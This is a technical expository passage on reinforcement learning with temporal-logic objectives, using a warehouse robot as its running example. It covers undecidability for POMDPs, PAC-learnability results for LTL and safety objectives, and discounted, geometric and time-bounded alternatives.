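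A record requires many such comparisons. The environment counts it as correct if S scores in all of them and as incorrect if D scores in all of them. Usually neither happens, so the robot has to submit the record repeatedly. The environment sends the robot to the goal at the first "correct" verdict and bars it from the goal after ten "incorrect" verdicts. A genuine record is equally likely to get either verdict, so the probability of ten "incorrect" verdicts before the first "correct" one is 2⁻¹⁰, less than 0.001. A false record almost always gets "incorrect". The robot's best success probability is therefore above 0.99 if the machine halts and at most 0.01 if it doesn't. An algorithm that could tell whether this probability is above or below one half would solve the halting problem.

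Rote estimates that a computation of m steps needs about 5 · 4^(m²) copies of the record, or roughly 8 × 10⁶⁰ for m = 10. Nobody will build a warehouse that large, but an algorithm for all POMDPs would have to handle it.

The gap between 0.01 and 0.99 means that even rough approximation is impossible. Chatterjee, Chmelik and Tracol (2013), in *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives*, recall that for any fixed ε below one half, no algorithm can tell a best success probability of at least 1 − ε from one of at most ε. This also rules out PAC learning. If a learner returned a near-best finite-memory policy after a number of steps that the designer could calculate in advance, the designer could run the learner in a simulation of the environment, calculate the policy's probability of success, and tell the two cases apart.

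The difficulty also arises in small environments. Rote (2025), in *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness Is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton*, constructs a blind problem with seven states and fixed transition probabilities in which only the starting distribution varies. No algorithm can decide for every starting distribution whether the success probability can exceed 1/7.

### Questions that stay decidable

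Asking for success with probability 1 is sometimes easier than asking for a threshold. Chatterjee and colleagues give these results for POMDPs, where "EXPTIME-complete" means that exponential time is enough and that no polynomial-time algorithm exists:

| Objective | Probability 1, any policy | Probability 1, finite memory | Above a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
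| Persistence | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |
| All omega-regular | undecidable | EXPTIME-complete | undecidable |

For recurrence, and so for reachability, the robot only has to track the set of states it might be in. The exact probabilities don't matter, and n states have at most 2ⁿ such sets. For persistence this is not enough, and some problems can be solved only by a policy with infinite memory. Chatterjee and colleagues argue that a controller must have finite memory to be buildable, so the middle column is the one that matters in practice. They prove that if any finite number of memory states suffices, then 2 to the power 3d|S| does, where d is the number of priorities. For ten states and three priorities that is about 10²⁷, so a decidable problem may still be impractical to solve. Restricting policies to finite memory does not make threshold problems decidable, because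 the robot's list of actions in the coin construction is already finite.

These results assume that the designer knows P exactly. After a few hundred trials he has only a range for each probability, say 0.55 to 0.65 for "east". Latha, Reji and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, let an adversary choose the probabilities from such ranges, afresh at every step. They prove that the resulting problem is equivalent to a game in which agent and adversary take turns. This allowed them to carry over known results about games for four questions:

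- **Sure:** can a policy make every possible trajectory pass?
- **Almost-sure:** can a policy pass with probability 1?
- **Limit-sure:** is there, for every ε > 0, a policy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε?
- **Threshold:** is the best guaranteed probability at least p?

Almost-sure and limit-sure differ when the state is hidden. Suppose one of two doors leads to the dock and the other to the pit, and the robot can listen at them through a noisy microphone. By listening longer, the robot can raise its probability of choosing correctly arbitrarily close to 1, but the probability never reaches 1.

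| Question | Objective | State visible to both | Hidden from agent only | Hidden from both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | safety, reachability | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| | recurrence, persistence | quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| | all omega-regular | NP ∩ coNP | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| Almost-sure | safety | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
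| | reachability | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| | recurrence | quadratic time | EXPTIME-complete | open |
| | persistence | quadratic time | undecidable | undecidable |
| | all omega-regular | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |
| Limit-sure | safety | linear time | EXPTIME-complete | EXPTIME-complete |
| | reachability | linear time | undecidable | undecidable |
| | recurrence, persistence | quadratic time | undecidable | undecidable |
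| | all omega-regular | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |
| Threshold | all five | NP ∩ coNP | undecidable | undecidable |

Every problem in the "visible" column is decidable, so the undecidability comes from the hidden state, not from uncertainty about P. "NP ∩ coNP" means that both "yes" and "no" answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly, though nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm. These entries have recently improved. Berthon, Katoen and Zhou's *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* converts the general games into reachability games in polynomial time, and *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) solves those in quasipolynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial.

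The model is pessimistic because the adversary can change the floor's slipperiness at every step to whatever is worst for the robot, while a real floor's slipperiness is fixed but unknown to the designer. A policy that passes the robust check is therefore safe to rely on if the ranges are right, but one that fails may still do well.

### What a designer can still do

Undecidability means that no single algorithm answers the question for every POMDP. It leaves several options for a particular one.

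A limit on the number of steps makes the problem finite. A blind robot with four actions has 4²⁰, or about a trillion, possible lists of 20 actions, and a computer could in principle try them all. For reachability, raising the limit gives lower bounds that rise toward the best value. The search will eventually find a policy that beats the threshold if one exists. Otherwise it goes on forever, and the designer can never be sure that a slightly longer plan wouldn't work. This is often acceptable, because a policy that succeeds with probability 0.93 is useful whether or not a better one exists.

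He can also fix the size of the policy's memory in advance. With five memory states, for example, the question becomes whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities in finitely many unknowns has a solution. This is decidable, though often slow to compute. If there is no solution, that rules out only policies of that size.

When rewards are discounted, late steps count for so little that a plan for a long enough finite horizon comes within any chosen ε of the best value, even in a POMDP. Reachability has no such horizon, since the robot may earn its whole score at step one million.

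The most effective remedy may be to change the hardware. If floor markers let the robot determine its exact position, and nothing else relevant is hidden, the POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP and the four-step method applies again.

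## Check whether a finite number of samples can be enough

A designer who knows P can solve any omega-regular objective as long as the agent can see the state. But a learner has only samples, and for most of these objectives no number of samples fixed in advance is enough. Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary. A robot can therefore learn "reach the dock within 15 steps" with a PAC guarantee, but not "reach the dock".

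Whether a finite number of samples can be enough depends on what the formula means, not on which operators it contains. For example, F dock ∨ G ¬dock contains both "eventually" and "always", but every trajectory satisfies it, so it is finitary.

### Two levers

The proof starts with two small environments. In warehouse terms, the robot stands in a hall with two levers. One opens a door to the dock and the other opens a trapdoor to the pit. Each pull works with probability p, and otherwise nothing happens. In environment A the left lever opens the dock door, and in environment B the right lever does. The robot cannot leave the dock or the pit, and the objective is F dock.

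A robot that always pulls the dock lever gets there with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep pulling. The best value is therefore 1 in both environments. The difficulty is finding out which lever to pull:

1. **No policy is good in both environments.** Until a lever works, the robot sees the same hall in A and B, so any given policy behaves the same way in both. With probability 1, some lever eventually works. If it is the left one, the robot reaches the dock in A and the pit in B, and if it is the right one, the reverse happens. The policy's success probabilities in A and B therefore add up to exactly 1. If ε is below one half, an ε-optimal policy needs a success probability above one half, so no policy can be ε-optimal in both.
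2. **Without a working pull, the learner can only guess.** If no pull works during training, the data look the same in A and B. The learner's chance of returning an ε-optimal policy is then at most one half in at least one of them.
3. **Training may well contain no working pull.** Each sample is a working pull with probability at most p, so N samples contain none with probability at least (1 − p)ᴺ.

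So in at least one of the environments, the learner fails with probability at least ½(1 − p)ᴺ. A PAC guarantee requires this to be at most δ. Taking logarithms, and remembering that log(1 − p) is negative, gives

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

| p | Samples needed for δ = 0.1 | Samples needed for δ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 161 | 390 |
| 0.001 | 1,609 | 3,911 |
| 0.000001 | 1.6 million | 3.9 million |

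For small p the bound is close to log(1/(2δ))/p, so it grows like 1/p. It grows much more slowly as δ shrinks, and it does not depend on ε as long as ε is below one half. The manager needs the same number of samples whether the robot must reach the dock 60% of the time or 99%. The bound is also tight for these two environments, because a learner that pulls levers until one works, and tosses a coin if none has worked after N pulls, fails with probability exactly ½(1 − p)ᴺ.

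Each of these sample sizes is manageable by itself (1.6 million pulls take less than three weeks at one pull per second), but a PAC learner has to fix its number of samples without knowing p. Both environments have three states and two actions whatever p is, so for given ε and δ, the function C in the definition of PAC gives the same number for every p. Suppose that number is a billion. If p = 10⁻¹⁰, a billion pulls all fail with probability about 0.9, so in one of the two environments the learner fails with probability at least 0.45. The same argument applies to any larger number if p is small enough.

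The negative result would still hold without the polynomial limit in Yang and colleagues' definition of PAC. Jothimurugan and colleagues stress that it holds when the bound is any function of ε, δ and the size of the environment, however fast that function grows.

### From one formula to every non-finitary formula

Yang and colleagues used what they call uncommittable words to extend the argument from F dock to all other non-finitary formulas. A word is an infinite sequence of the letters that an automaton reads. Suppose a word that satisfies the formula begins with some finite sequence w_a and then repeats another, w_b, forever. It is uncommittable if there are finite sequences w_c and w_d such that switching to w_c and then repeating w_d forever violates the formula, no matter how many times w_b repeats before the switch. A word that violates the formula is uncommittable if a switch of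 this kind always satisfies it.

In other words, the robot can go round the same loop as often as it likes without committing itself to success or failure:

| Formula | The loop | Verdict if it never ends | A switch that reverses the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| F dock | wait in the hall | false | go to the dock |
| G ¬wet | wait in the hall | true | step onto the wet floor |
| G F shelfA | walk between the hall and shelf A | true | stay in the hall for good |

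A finitary formula has no such words, because after H steps nothing can reverse the verdict.

Any uncommittable word gives a new pair of lever environments. For G F shelfA, the robot walks back and forth between the hall and shelf A and pulls one of two levers on each round trip. Usually nothing happens, but with probability p the lever works. When it works, one lever locks the robot into its round trips, and the other locks it into a room without shelves. The trajectory satisfies G F shelfA exactly when the first lever to work is the one that locks the robot into its round trips. Learning this task is therefore the same problem as learning F dock with the original levers, and the same lower bound applies. The new environments may have more states, but the number of states depends only on the formula, so p can still be arbitrarily small without adding states.

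It remains to show that every non-finitary formula has an uncommittable word. Yang and colleagues take a deterministic automaton for the formula and look at its cycles. A cycle is accepting if repeating it forever satisfies the formula, and rejecting if not. Suppose that no accepting cycle reachable from the start state has a path to a rejecting cycle. Then the formula is certain to hold once the automaton enters an accepting cycle, and is false if the automaton never enters one. This makes it a guarantee formula, like F dock. So the automaton for any formula outside the guarantee class must have a reachable accepting cycle with a path to a rejecting one. The letters from the start state to the accepting cycle form w_a, those around that cycle form w_b, those from there to the rejecting cycle form w_c, and those around the rejecting cycle form w_d.

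The same argument with "accepting" and "rejecting" swapped shows that any formula outside the safety class has an uncommittable word that violates it. Finitary formulas are those in both classes, so every other formula is outside at least one and has an uncommittable word.

The manager's first three demands are all non-finitary LTL formulas, so none of them is PAC-learnable as stated. LTL cannot express the battery demand, so the theorem does not cover it, but the same construction shows that it is not PAC-learnable either. The robot meets that demand while it stays idle, but it could overdraw the battery after any number of idle steps. One lever can leave it idle forever, and the other can start draining the battery.

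### Why finitary objectives are learnable

Suppose the manager changes the objective in the lever environments to "reach the dock within 15 steps". With p = 0.001, the best policy succeeds with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁵, or about 0.015. Even a policy that never succeeds is therefore ε-optimal for ε = 0.05, so the learner no longer needs to know which lever is which. In general, a transition with probability p affects the first H steps with probability at most Hp, so a transition too rare to show up in a long training run has little effect on the chance of success within H steps. With F dock, the robot can wait as long as necessary for the rare transition, so that transition determines whether it succeeds.

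To prove that every finitary formula is PAC-learnable, Yang and colleagues convert it into rewards. As with the errand to shelf A and the dock, they form the product MDP and give a single reward of 1 when the robot satisfies the formula. The expected total reward, without discounting, is then the probability of satisfying the formula. No reward arrives after step H, so the learner only has to maximise the total reward over H steps, a problem for which PAC algorithms already existed. The proof uses one called ORLC, which Christoph Dann, Lihong Li and colleagues published in 2019. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it needs at most

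(|S||A|H³/ε² + |S|²|A|H⁴/ε) · log(1/δ)

samples, where |S| is now the number of product states. There is no transition probability in this expression, so the designer can evaluate it before training.

With 60 product states, four actions, H = 15 and ε = 0.05, the expression in brackets is about 15 billion. The number of automaton states can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. The definition of PAC allows this because it treats the formula as fixed. The expression is an upper bound for one algorithm, which may need far fewer samples in practice. Still, an objective can be PAC-learnable even if the guarantee requires more samples than anyone could collect.

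### Experiments with existing algorithms

Researchers had published several algorithms for learning LTL objectives before the theorem appeared. Yang and colleagues tested 15 of them to see whether the number of samples they need depends on the transition probabilities. The 15 algorithms pair each of five ways of turning a formula into rewards with each of three standard learning methods (Q-learning, double Q-learning and SARSA).

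The first test used the lever environments with F dock as the objective (under other names). It covered five values of p, from 0.1 down to 0.001, and 21 values of N, from 10 to 100,000. For each of the 105 combinations, each algorithm was trained repeatedly to estimate how often it returned a policy within 0.1 of the best value, until the standard deviation of the estimate was at most 0.01.

For each p, the success rate rises from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve as N increases, and lowering p moves the curve to the right. Yang and colleagues also read off how many samples an algorithm needs to reach a success rate of 0.9, and say this number grows exponentially as p falls. This wording is easy to misread, because their lower bound grows only like 1/p. They lower p by the same factor each time, so a number proportional to 1/p would also grow exponentially from one value to the next.

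The algorithms were certain to need more samples for smaller p in this test, since the theorem shows that every algorithm does in these environments. The second test is more informative because its environment came from an earlier case study. A robot crosses a grid to reach a goal. Some cells trap it permanently, and on the others it fails to move with a probability that Yang and colleagues varied between 0.6 and 0.9. The results were similar, but the range of probabilities is narrow, and one grid is not much evidence about environments in general.

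In practice, a designer who has trained for 10,000 steps can't tell how far up the curve he is, because he doesn't know p and so doesn't know which curve he is on.

### The theorem of Alur and colleagues

At about the same time, Alur and colleagues proved that no PAC algorithm exists for the class of safety objectives. Their proof also uses two environments that are hard to tell apart, but the danger is in a different place.

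Suppose the robot must never touch the wet floor. It can stay in the hall or move to an aisle, from which it cannot return. In one environment, the hall is safe, but in the aisle the robot slips onto the wet floor with probability d at every step. In the other, the aisle is safe and the robot slips in the hall. A policy that is ε-optimal when the hall is safe must keep the robot in the hall forever with probability at least 1 − ε. The same policy lands the robot on the wet floor with probability at least 1 − ε when the hall is slippery. If ε is below one half, no policy is ε-optimal in both environments.

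Under Alur and colleagues' definition of PAC, the learner outputs one policy per step, and with probability at least, say, 0.9, at most N of these policies fail to be ε-optimal. So in each environment, most of the first 2N + 1 policies must be ε-optimal with probability at least 0.9. If d is small enough (for example, 0.00005 when N = 1,000), the robot also has at least a 0.9 chance of not slipping during those 2N + 1 steps. Both happen together with probability at least 0.8.

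Suppose the same learner is trained in a third environment, where the robot never slips. Any training run without a slip is at least as likely there as in the other two. So with probability at least 0.8, most of its policies are good for the environment with the safe hall, and with probability at least 0.8, most are good for the one with the safe aisle. These two events exclude each other, so their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, and no such learner exists.

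The same proof, with small changes, applies to reachability objectives. It also rules out PAC algorithms for limit-average rewards, because a limit-average reward can express a safety objective. Switching from logic to rewards is therefore not enough to get a PAC guarantee.

As Yang and colleagues point out, this theorem is weaker than theirs in that it shows only that some safety objective is not PAC-learnable, which leaves open whether others are. Their theorem determines whether each LTL formula is PAC-learnable. But the proof by Alur and colleagues makes it easier to see that the cause is a lack of robustness. The transition probabilities in the two environments differ by at most d, yet the best policy for one has value 0 in the other. Michael Littman and colleagues had already described an environment with this property in 2017. By contrast, with discounted or finite-horizon rewards,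 a small enough change in the probabilities changes the value of every policy only slightly.

### What the theorem leaves open

For every learner and every number of samples, there is an environment in which the learner fails. This does not mean that there is a single environment in which every learner fails. The learner that pulls levers until one works succeeds with probability 1 for any p above zero, but how long this will take can't be known beforehand.

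Yang and colleagues prove the theorem for a learner that has more help than most real ones get. It can return to the start at any time, and it can even sample any action in any state without first reaching that state. Its memory and computing time are unlimited. Within the theorem's scope, a faster computer, a larger neural network or a better exploration strategy therefore cannot provide the missing guarantee.

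The problem arises even when there is no choice between actions. Akshay and colleagues found the same obstacle when only checking a proof that a given policy reaches its target. If the last move to the target has not yet occurred in the samples, it may be rare or impossible. The proof is valid if the move is rare but invalid if it is impossible, and no number of samples fixed in advance can distinguish the two cases.

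However, both theorems are about worst cases, so they don't show how hard typical environments are. Alur and colleagues say that existing algorithms for LTL work well in practice, even in environments with continuous states, and suggest that realistic environments may have extra structure that makes learning possible. Experiments by Akshay and colleagues also show how pessimistic a worst-case analysis can be. They computed proofs of reachability for seven environments using slightly wrong transition probabilities, then checked them against the correct ones. All seven proofs remained valid, although the theory guaranteed this for only four. In an environment with 100 states, a single rare transition made the theoretical condition fail by a wide margin, while the proof itself was far from failing. Seven examples cannot establish what is typical, and the researchers chose the errors themselves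 instead of estimating the probabilities from samples. But the results are a reason not to assume that typical environments are as hard as the lever environments.

### Intractable, or missing an assumption?

Yang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning for non-finitary LTL objectives is intractable. They consider this unacceptable for systems whose behavior needs strong guarantees, such as traffic control and autonomous vehicles. On this reading, a designer who needs a guarantee should change the objective.

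Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, suggest another reading, in which the number of states and actions does not fully capture how complex an environment is. An environment with p = 10⁻¹⁰ is harder than one with p = 0.1, and a definition of PAC that treats them as equally hard is too strict. Average rewards have the same problem, which Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh dealt with in 2002 by letting the number of samples also depend on how quickly a policy's average reward settles. Perez and colleagues similarly obtain a PAC algorithm for omega-regular objectives by adding an input that measures how soon a trajectory shows its long-run behaviour. In the lever environments, this takes longer as p falls. Knowing the minimum transition probability would also be enough.

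*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (2026) shows why such an assumption helps. Suppose the designer knows that some best policy takes at most L steps on average to reach the target, counting only the runs that do reach it. Then stopping every run after H = 2(L + 1)/ε steps lowers that policy's success probability by at most ε/2. An algorithm for the finite-horizon version, run with tolerance ε/2, therefore gives an ε-optimal policy for the original objective. With L = 99 and ε = 0.05, H is 4,000. This result is consistent with the finitary theorem because the assumption makes the objective close enough to finitary.

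The second reading more accurately describes what Yang and colleagues proved, since all their counterexamples rely on a probability that the learner cannot bound. But the designer still has to find the missing fact, which samples alone cannot supply. A thousand pulls without result are likely whether p is one in a million or one in a billion.

Somebody therefore has to know something about the environment before training starts. A designer who wrote the simulator can read the smallest probability off the code. In a physical warehouse, the manufacturer of the levers might guarantee that a pull works with probability at least one in a thousand. When nobody can vouch for such a figure, the designer has no PAC guarantee under either reading, so the difference between them has no practical importance.

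## Replace the objective by one that early steps nearly settle

A designer who can't guarantee anything about the environment can still get a PAC guarantee by changing the objective. The finitary theorem covers only LTL formulas, which score every trajectory either 0 or 1. Many more objectives are learnable if scores can also fall between 0 and 1. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) proved in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* that every continuous and computable objective is PAC-learnable.

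### How many steps fix the score

An objective is continuous if, for every ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two trajectories with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. A modulus of continuity is a function that gives a suitable H for each ε.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and are discounted with γ = 0.9. If two trajectories agree for H steps, then by the earlier bound on late rewards, their totals differ by at most 0.9ᴴ/(1 − 0.9) = 10 · 0.9ᴴ. Keeping this bound to at most ε = 0.01 requires 0.9ᴴ ≤ 0.001, so H must be at least 66. With γ = 0.99, H would have to be at least 917.

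F dock has no such H. Suppose one robot waits in the hall forever, and another waits there for H steps and then goes to the dock. Their first H steps are the same, but they score 0 and 1, however large H is. A pass-or-fail objective only gives scores of 0 or 1, so two scores within 0.5 of each other must be equal. The continuous pass-or-fail objectives are therefore exactly the finitary ones.

Every computable objective is continuous, because the algorithm that calculates its score reads only finitely many steps before giving an answer of the desired accuracy. The designer can also use this algorithm to find H, by running it on every possible sequence of H steps for H = 1, 2, 3 and so on, until it never needs to read past step H.

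Continuity alone bounds the number of samples, and computability ensures that the learner can be a program. For example, suppose the robot earns a discounted reward for being at the dock at step t, but only if the t-th computer program eventually halts. With γ = 0.9, H is still 66 for ε = 0.01, but by Turing's theorem no algorithm can calculate the score to arbitrary accuracy.

### From a continuous objective to a finite horizon

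The proof turns the objective into a finite-horizon reward problem:

1. Find the H that belongs to ε/3.
2. Score each sequence of H steps as if one fixed state and action followed it forever. This changes the score of any trajectory by at most ε/3.
3. Treat the whole history so far as the state, and pay a single reward at step H, equal to this score.
4. Run a PAC algorithm for finite-horizon rewards, such as ORLC, with tolerance ε/3.

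The resulting policy is ε-optimal because it loses at most ε/3 from imperfect learning, ε/3 from the error in scoring the learned policy, and ε/3 from the error in scoring the best one. (Yang and colleagues divide ε by two instead of three, which overlooks one of the scoring errors but doesn't affect the theorem.) H depends on the objective and ε but not on the transition probabilities, so the designer can calculate the number of samples in advance.

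The condition is not necessary for PAC-learnability. Suppose a robot fails only if it spends one step away from the dock, visits it, spends two steps away, visits it, spends three steps away, and so on forever. This objective is not continuous, because after any finite part of the pattern the robot can still either complete it or break it. But a policy with finite memory has probability zero of producing the whole pattern in a finite environment, so every memoryless policy is optimal and the learner can return any of them. In Yang's second example, a non-computable constant is added to a learnable objective. The scores are no longer computable, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Both examples are contrived, and Yang conjectures that the condition covers most if not all of the PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

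### Memory is a cost, not an obstacle

The condition does not limit how much memory it takes to calculate the score. For the battery demand, the manager could set the score to 1 − γⁿ, where n is the first step at which the robot overdraws, or to 1 if it never does. Calculating this score takes an unbounded counter, but the objective is PAC-learnable because the scores of two trajectories that agree for H steps differ by at most γᴴ. An objective that depends on the distant future is usually unlearnable, even if checking it takes little memory. For example, a two-state automaton can check G F shelfA, but that objective is neither continuous nor PAC-learnable.

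Memory does make learning harder. The proof's construction stores the entire history, which makes it unusable in practice. With 60 states, four actions and H = 66, there are about 10¹⁵⁷ possible histories. A reward machine stores only what matters for the score, so the learner can use the much smaller product. The ORLC bound still grows with the square of the number of product states. In the earlier example, with 60 product states and a bound of about 15 billion, ten times as many machine states would raise the bound to about 1.5 trillion.

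The learner can avoid some of that increase. It knows the machine, so it can pool everything it has seen in the hall, whatever state the machine was in. But it still has to work out an action for every product state. Yang's bounds are for a fixed objective, and the thesis leaves open how the number of samples should depend on the objective's complexity.

Yang and colleagues applied their theorem to three kinds of objective, which were reward machines, geometric LTL, and a reward scheme that has tunable parameters and approaches LTL. The reward scheme is from *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2019).

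### Geometric LTL: operators that expire

*Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu and colleagues, 2017) proposed a version of LTL in which each temporal operator has a fixed probability θ of expiring at every step. F_θ dock is true if the robot reaches the dock before the operator expires, and G_θ ¬wet is true if the robot stays off the wet floor until then. A trajectory's score is the probability, over the random expiry times, that the formula is true. If the robot first reaches the dock at step n, F_θ dock scores (1 − θ)ⁿ. If it first touches the wet floor at step m, G_θ ¬wet scores 1 − (1 − θ)ᵐ.

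This removes the sudden jumps that make LTL unlearnable. In the earlier hall example, the robot may slip onto the wet floor with a tiny probability d at every step. Under G ¬wet, staying in the hall is worth 1 if d = 0 and 0 if d = 0.00005. Under G_θ ¬wet with θ = 0.1, the two values are 1 and about 0.9996.

Littman and colleagues also give a reason to prefer such formulas to ordinary rewards. Suppose the robot should reach the dock without touching the wet floor first. One route crosses a single wet tile. The other is dry, but with probability p the robot slides into a puddle and stays there forever. The dry route is better for any p below 1, since the wet one always fails. With γ = 0.8 and a reward of 1 for reaching the dock, a penalty above 0.16 per wet step produces the right choice if p = 0.1, but no penalty does if p = 0.3. The discounted penalty for staying in the puddle is five times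 that for crossing one tile, so once p reaches 0.2, the dry route's expected penalty is at least as high as the wet one's. The formula ¬wet U_θ dock gives 0 to every trajectory that touches the wet floor before the dock, so the dry route scores higher for any p below 1.

The product also stays small, because it does not have to count steps. In one of Littman and colleagues' examples, an agent in a 25-cell grid must reach a red cell without entering a blue one, and then reach a green cell. The product for this task has 98 states.

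However, nesting operators can greatly lengthen the horizon H. Yang and colleagues prove continuity by noting that if all operators expire at the same step, nothing later affects the score. For θ = 0.1 and ε = 0.01, their argument gives H = 44 for one operator, 459 for two and 4,603 for three.

Expiring operators also favour speed. In the four-state warehouse from earlier, the long way to shelf A is slower but safer than the short cut, so it is better under F shelfA. It is still better under F_θ shelfA with θ = 0.1, with a value of 0.71 against 0.63 for the short cut. But with θ = 0.2 the short cut is better, with 0.56 against 0.55, so the best policy sends the robot into the pit 30% of the time instead of 10%.

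### Discounted LTL: later successes count for less

Discounted LTL gives each temporal operator a discount factor λ below 1 instead of a random expiry. F_λ dock scores λⁿ and G_λ ¬wet scores 1 − λᵐ, the same as in geometric LTL with λ = 1 − θ. The two languages differ when a formula combines several demands. In discounted LTL, "and" takes the lower of two scores and "or" takes the higher. In geometric LTL, the operators expire independently, so F_θ dock ∧ G_θ ¬wet scores the product of the two scores.

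*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) proved that discounted LTL is PAC-learnable. At most about the first log ε / log λ steps matter for determining a formula's value to within ε, where λ is the largest discount factor in the formula. For λ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, this is 44 steps, however many operators the formula has.

The best policy can still differ sharply from the one for the original formula. Suppose the dock is one step beyond the wet floor, or 200 steps away by a dry route. Under F dock ∧ G ¬wet, the dry route scores 1 and crossing the wet floor scores 0. Under the discounted version with λ = 0.99, the dry route scores only 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 0.13. The robot can do better by waiting in the hall, stepping onto the wet floor at step 68 and reaching the dock at step 69. This scores about 0.5 on both demands. (Geometric LTL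 leads to the same choice, with scores of about 0.25 and 0.13.)

Raising λ to 0.999 fixes this case, since the dry route then scores 0.82. But the number of steps that matter for ε = 0.01 rises from 459 to 4,603. A long enough detour would also bring the problem back for any λ below 1, as one would expect from the finitary theorem.

Recurrence changes even more. G_λ F_λ shelfA scores 1 minus the largest penalty for any gap between visits, where a gap of m steps that starts at step n has penalty λⁿ(1 − λᵐ). With λ = 0.99 again, suppose one robot reaches the shelf at step 10, keeps returning at least every ten steps, and parks in the hall for good at step 500. Its last gap is infinite but has a penalty below 0.01, so the score depends on the first gap and is 0.90. Another robot needs 12 steps for each visit but never stops, and it scores 0.89. The original formula gives the first robot 0 and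 the second 1.

If all operators share the same discount factor, a reward machine can reproduce the formula's score exactly, and standard algorithms for discounted rewards apply. Alur and colleagues build this machine from machines for the parts of the formula. For "or", the combined machine runs both parts and stores the difference between their totals, rescaled at each step to offset the discounting. Once the difference reaches 1, the part with the lower total can never catch up, so the machine drops it.

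When a formula uses different discount factors, the best policy may need infinite memory. Suppose the robot leaves the hall after a random delay, works at shelf A for as long as it likes and then goes to the dock. The formula is F₀.₉ G₀.₉₉ shelfA ∧ F₀.₉₉ dock, so the manager wants a long stretch of work that starts early, and also an early arrival at the dock. The robot does best to spend about 127 steps at the shelf after a delay of 10 steps, and about 475 after a delay of 50. The best policy therefore has to remember the delay, and finite memory can't always do that because the delay has no upper limit. A policy with finite memory can still come within any ε of the best value.

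Alur and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm can find an exactly optimal policy for such formulas in a known environment. Such an algorithm exists for ordinary LTL, but a PAC guarantee usually doesn't.

### Time-bounded formulas

The simplest replacement is a deadline. *Neurosymbolic Motion and Task Planning for Linear Temporal Logic Tasks* (2022) uses bounded LTL, which adds time windows to "until", "eventually" and "always". The formula φ U_[j,k] ψ requires ψ to become true between j and k steps from now, with φ true until then. Scores are again 1 or 0, and every formula is finitary. For example, G_[0,900] F_[0,100] shelfA requires that at each step up to step 900, the robot is at shelf A or reaches it within the next 100 steps, so the first 1,000 steps determine the score.

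Explicit windows are better than evaluating an ordinary formula on a run that stops at step H. Alur and colleagues point out that on such a run, G F shelfA and F G shelfA both mean that the robot is at shelf A at the last step, because no steps follow it.

A deadline makes everything after it irrelevant. Suppose the robot can either stand on a ledge that stays dry for 20 steps and then always tips it onto the wet floor, or walk to a permanently dry room with a 1% risk of slipping on the way. Under G ¬wet, the ledge is worth 0 and the room 0.99. If the manager asks only for 15 dry steps, the ledge is worth 1 and is the better choice.

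A later deadline would prevent this, but the larger term of the ORLC bound grows with H⁴, so doubling the deadline multiplies that term by 16. Windows also require memory. To check that the robot visits each of two shelves at least every 100 steps, a machine has to store how long ago the robot last visited each one, which can take about 10,000 states.

The manager's options now look like this:

| Demand | Geometric or discounted LTL | Time-bounded LTL |
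|---|---|---|
| Reach the dock | the sooner, the higher the score | by a deadline |
| Never enter the wet floor | the later the first lapse, the higher the score | no lapse before a deadline |
| Visit both shelves forever | frequent early visits matter most, and stopping late costs little | regular visits until a deadline |
| Never use more charge than it has taken on | no formula | a long formula for each deadline |
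| Be considerate to the staff | no formula | no formula |

If lateness really matters to the manager, a discount describes his wishes better than the original formula did. A deadline also describes them better if a contract sets a delivery time. But if he chose the discount or deadline only to make learning possible, he should check what the best policy does in cases like the ledge and the detour.

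### Keeping the original objective as a limit

A designer who wants to keep a non-computable objective such as G F shelfA can approximate it with a sequence of computable ones. Yang proves that nested limits of computable objectives can represent every objective the theory covers, although some also need a non-computable constant as an input.

Yang calls an objective κ limit PAC-learnable if there are PAC-learnable objectives κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, … that approach it in the following sense. Given a finite set of deterministic policies, for every policy in the set and every ε > 0, the probability that κₙ and κ differ by more than ε on a trajectory under that policy must go to zero as n grows. For large enough n, a near-best policy for κₙ within the set is then also near-best for κ. As with convergence in the limit, nobody can say in advance how large n must be.

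An objective that needs only one limit, such as F dock, always qualifies. The objective "go to the dock and return by exactly the same path" also qualifies, even though no finite automaton has enough memory to check it.

With two or more limits, the inner ones must grow fast enough compared with the outer ones. For G F shelfA, let κₙ require that, from each of the first n₁ steps, the robot visits the shelf again before step n₂. This fails if n₁ = n₂ = n, because the last starting point is then also the last step, and κₙ only requires the robot to be at the shelf at that step. G F shelfA reduces to the same requirement when a run is cut off.

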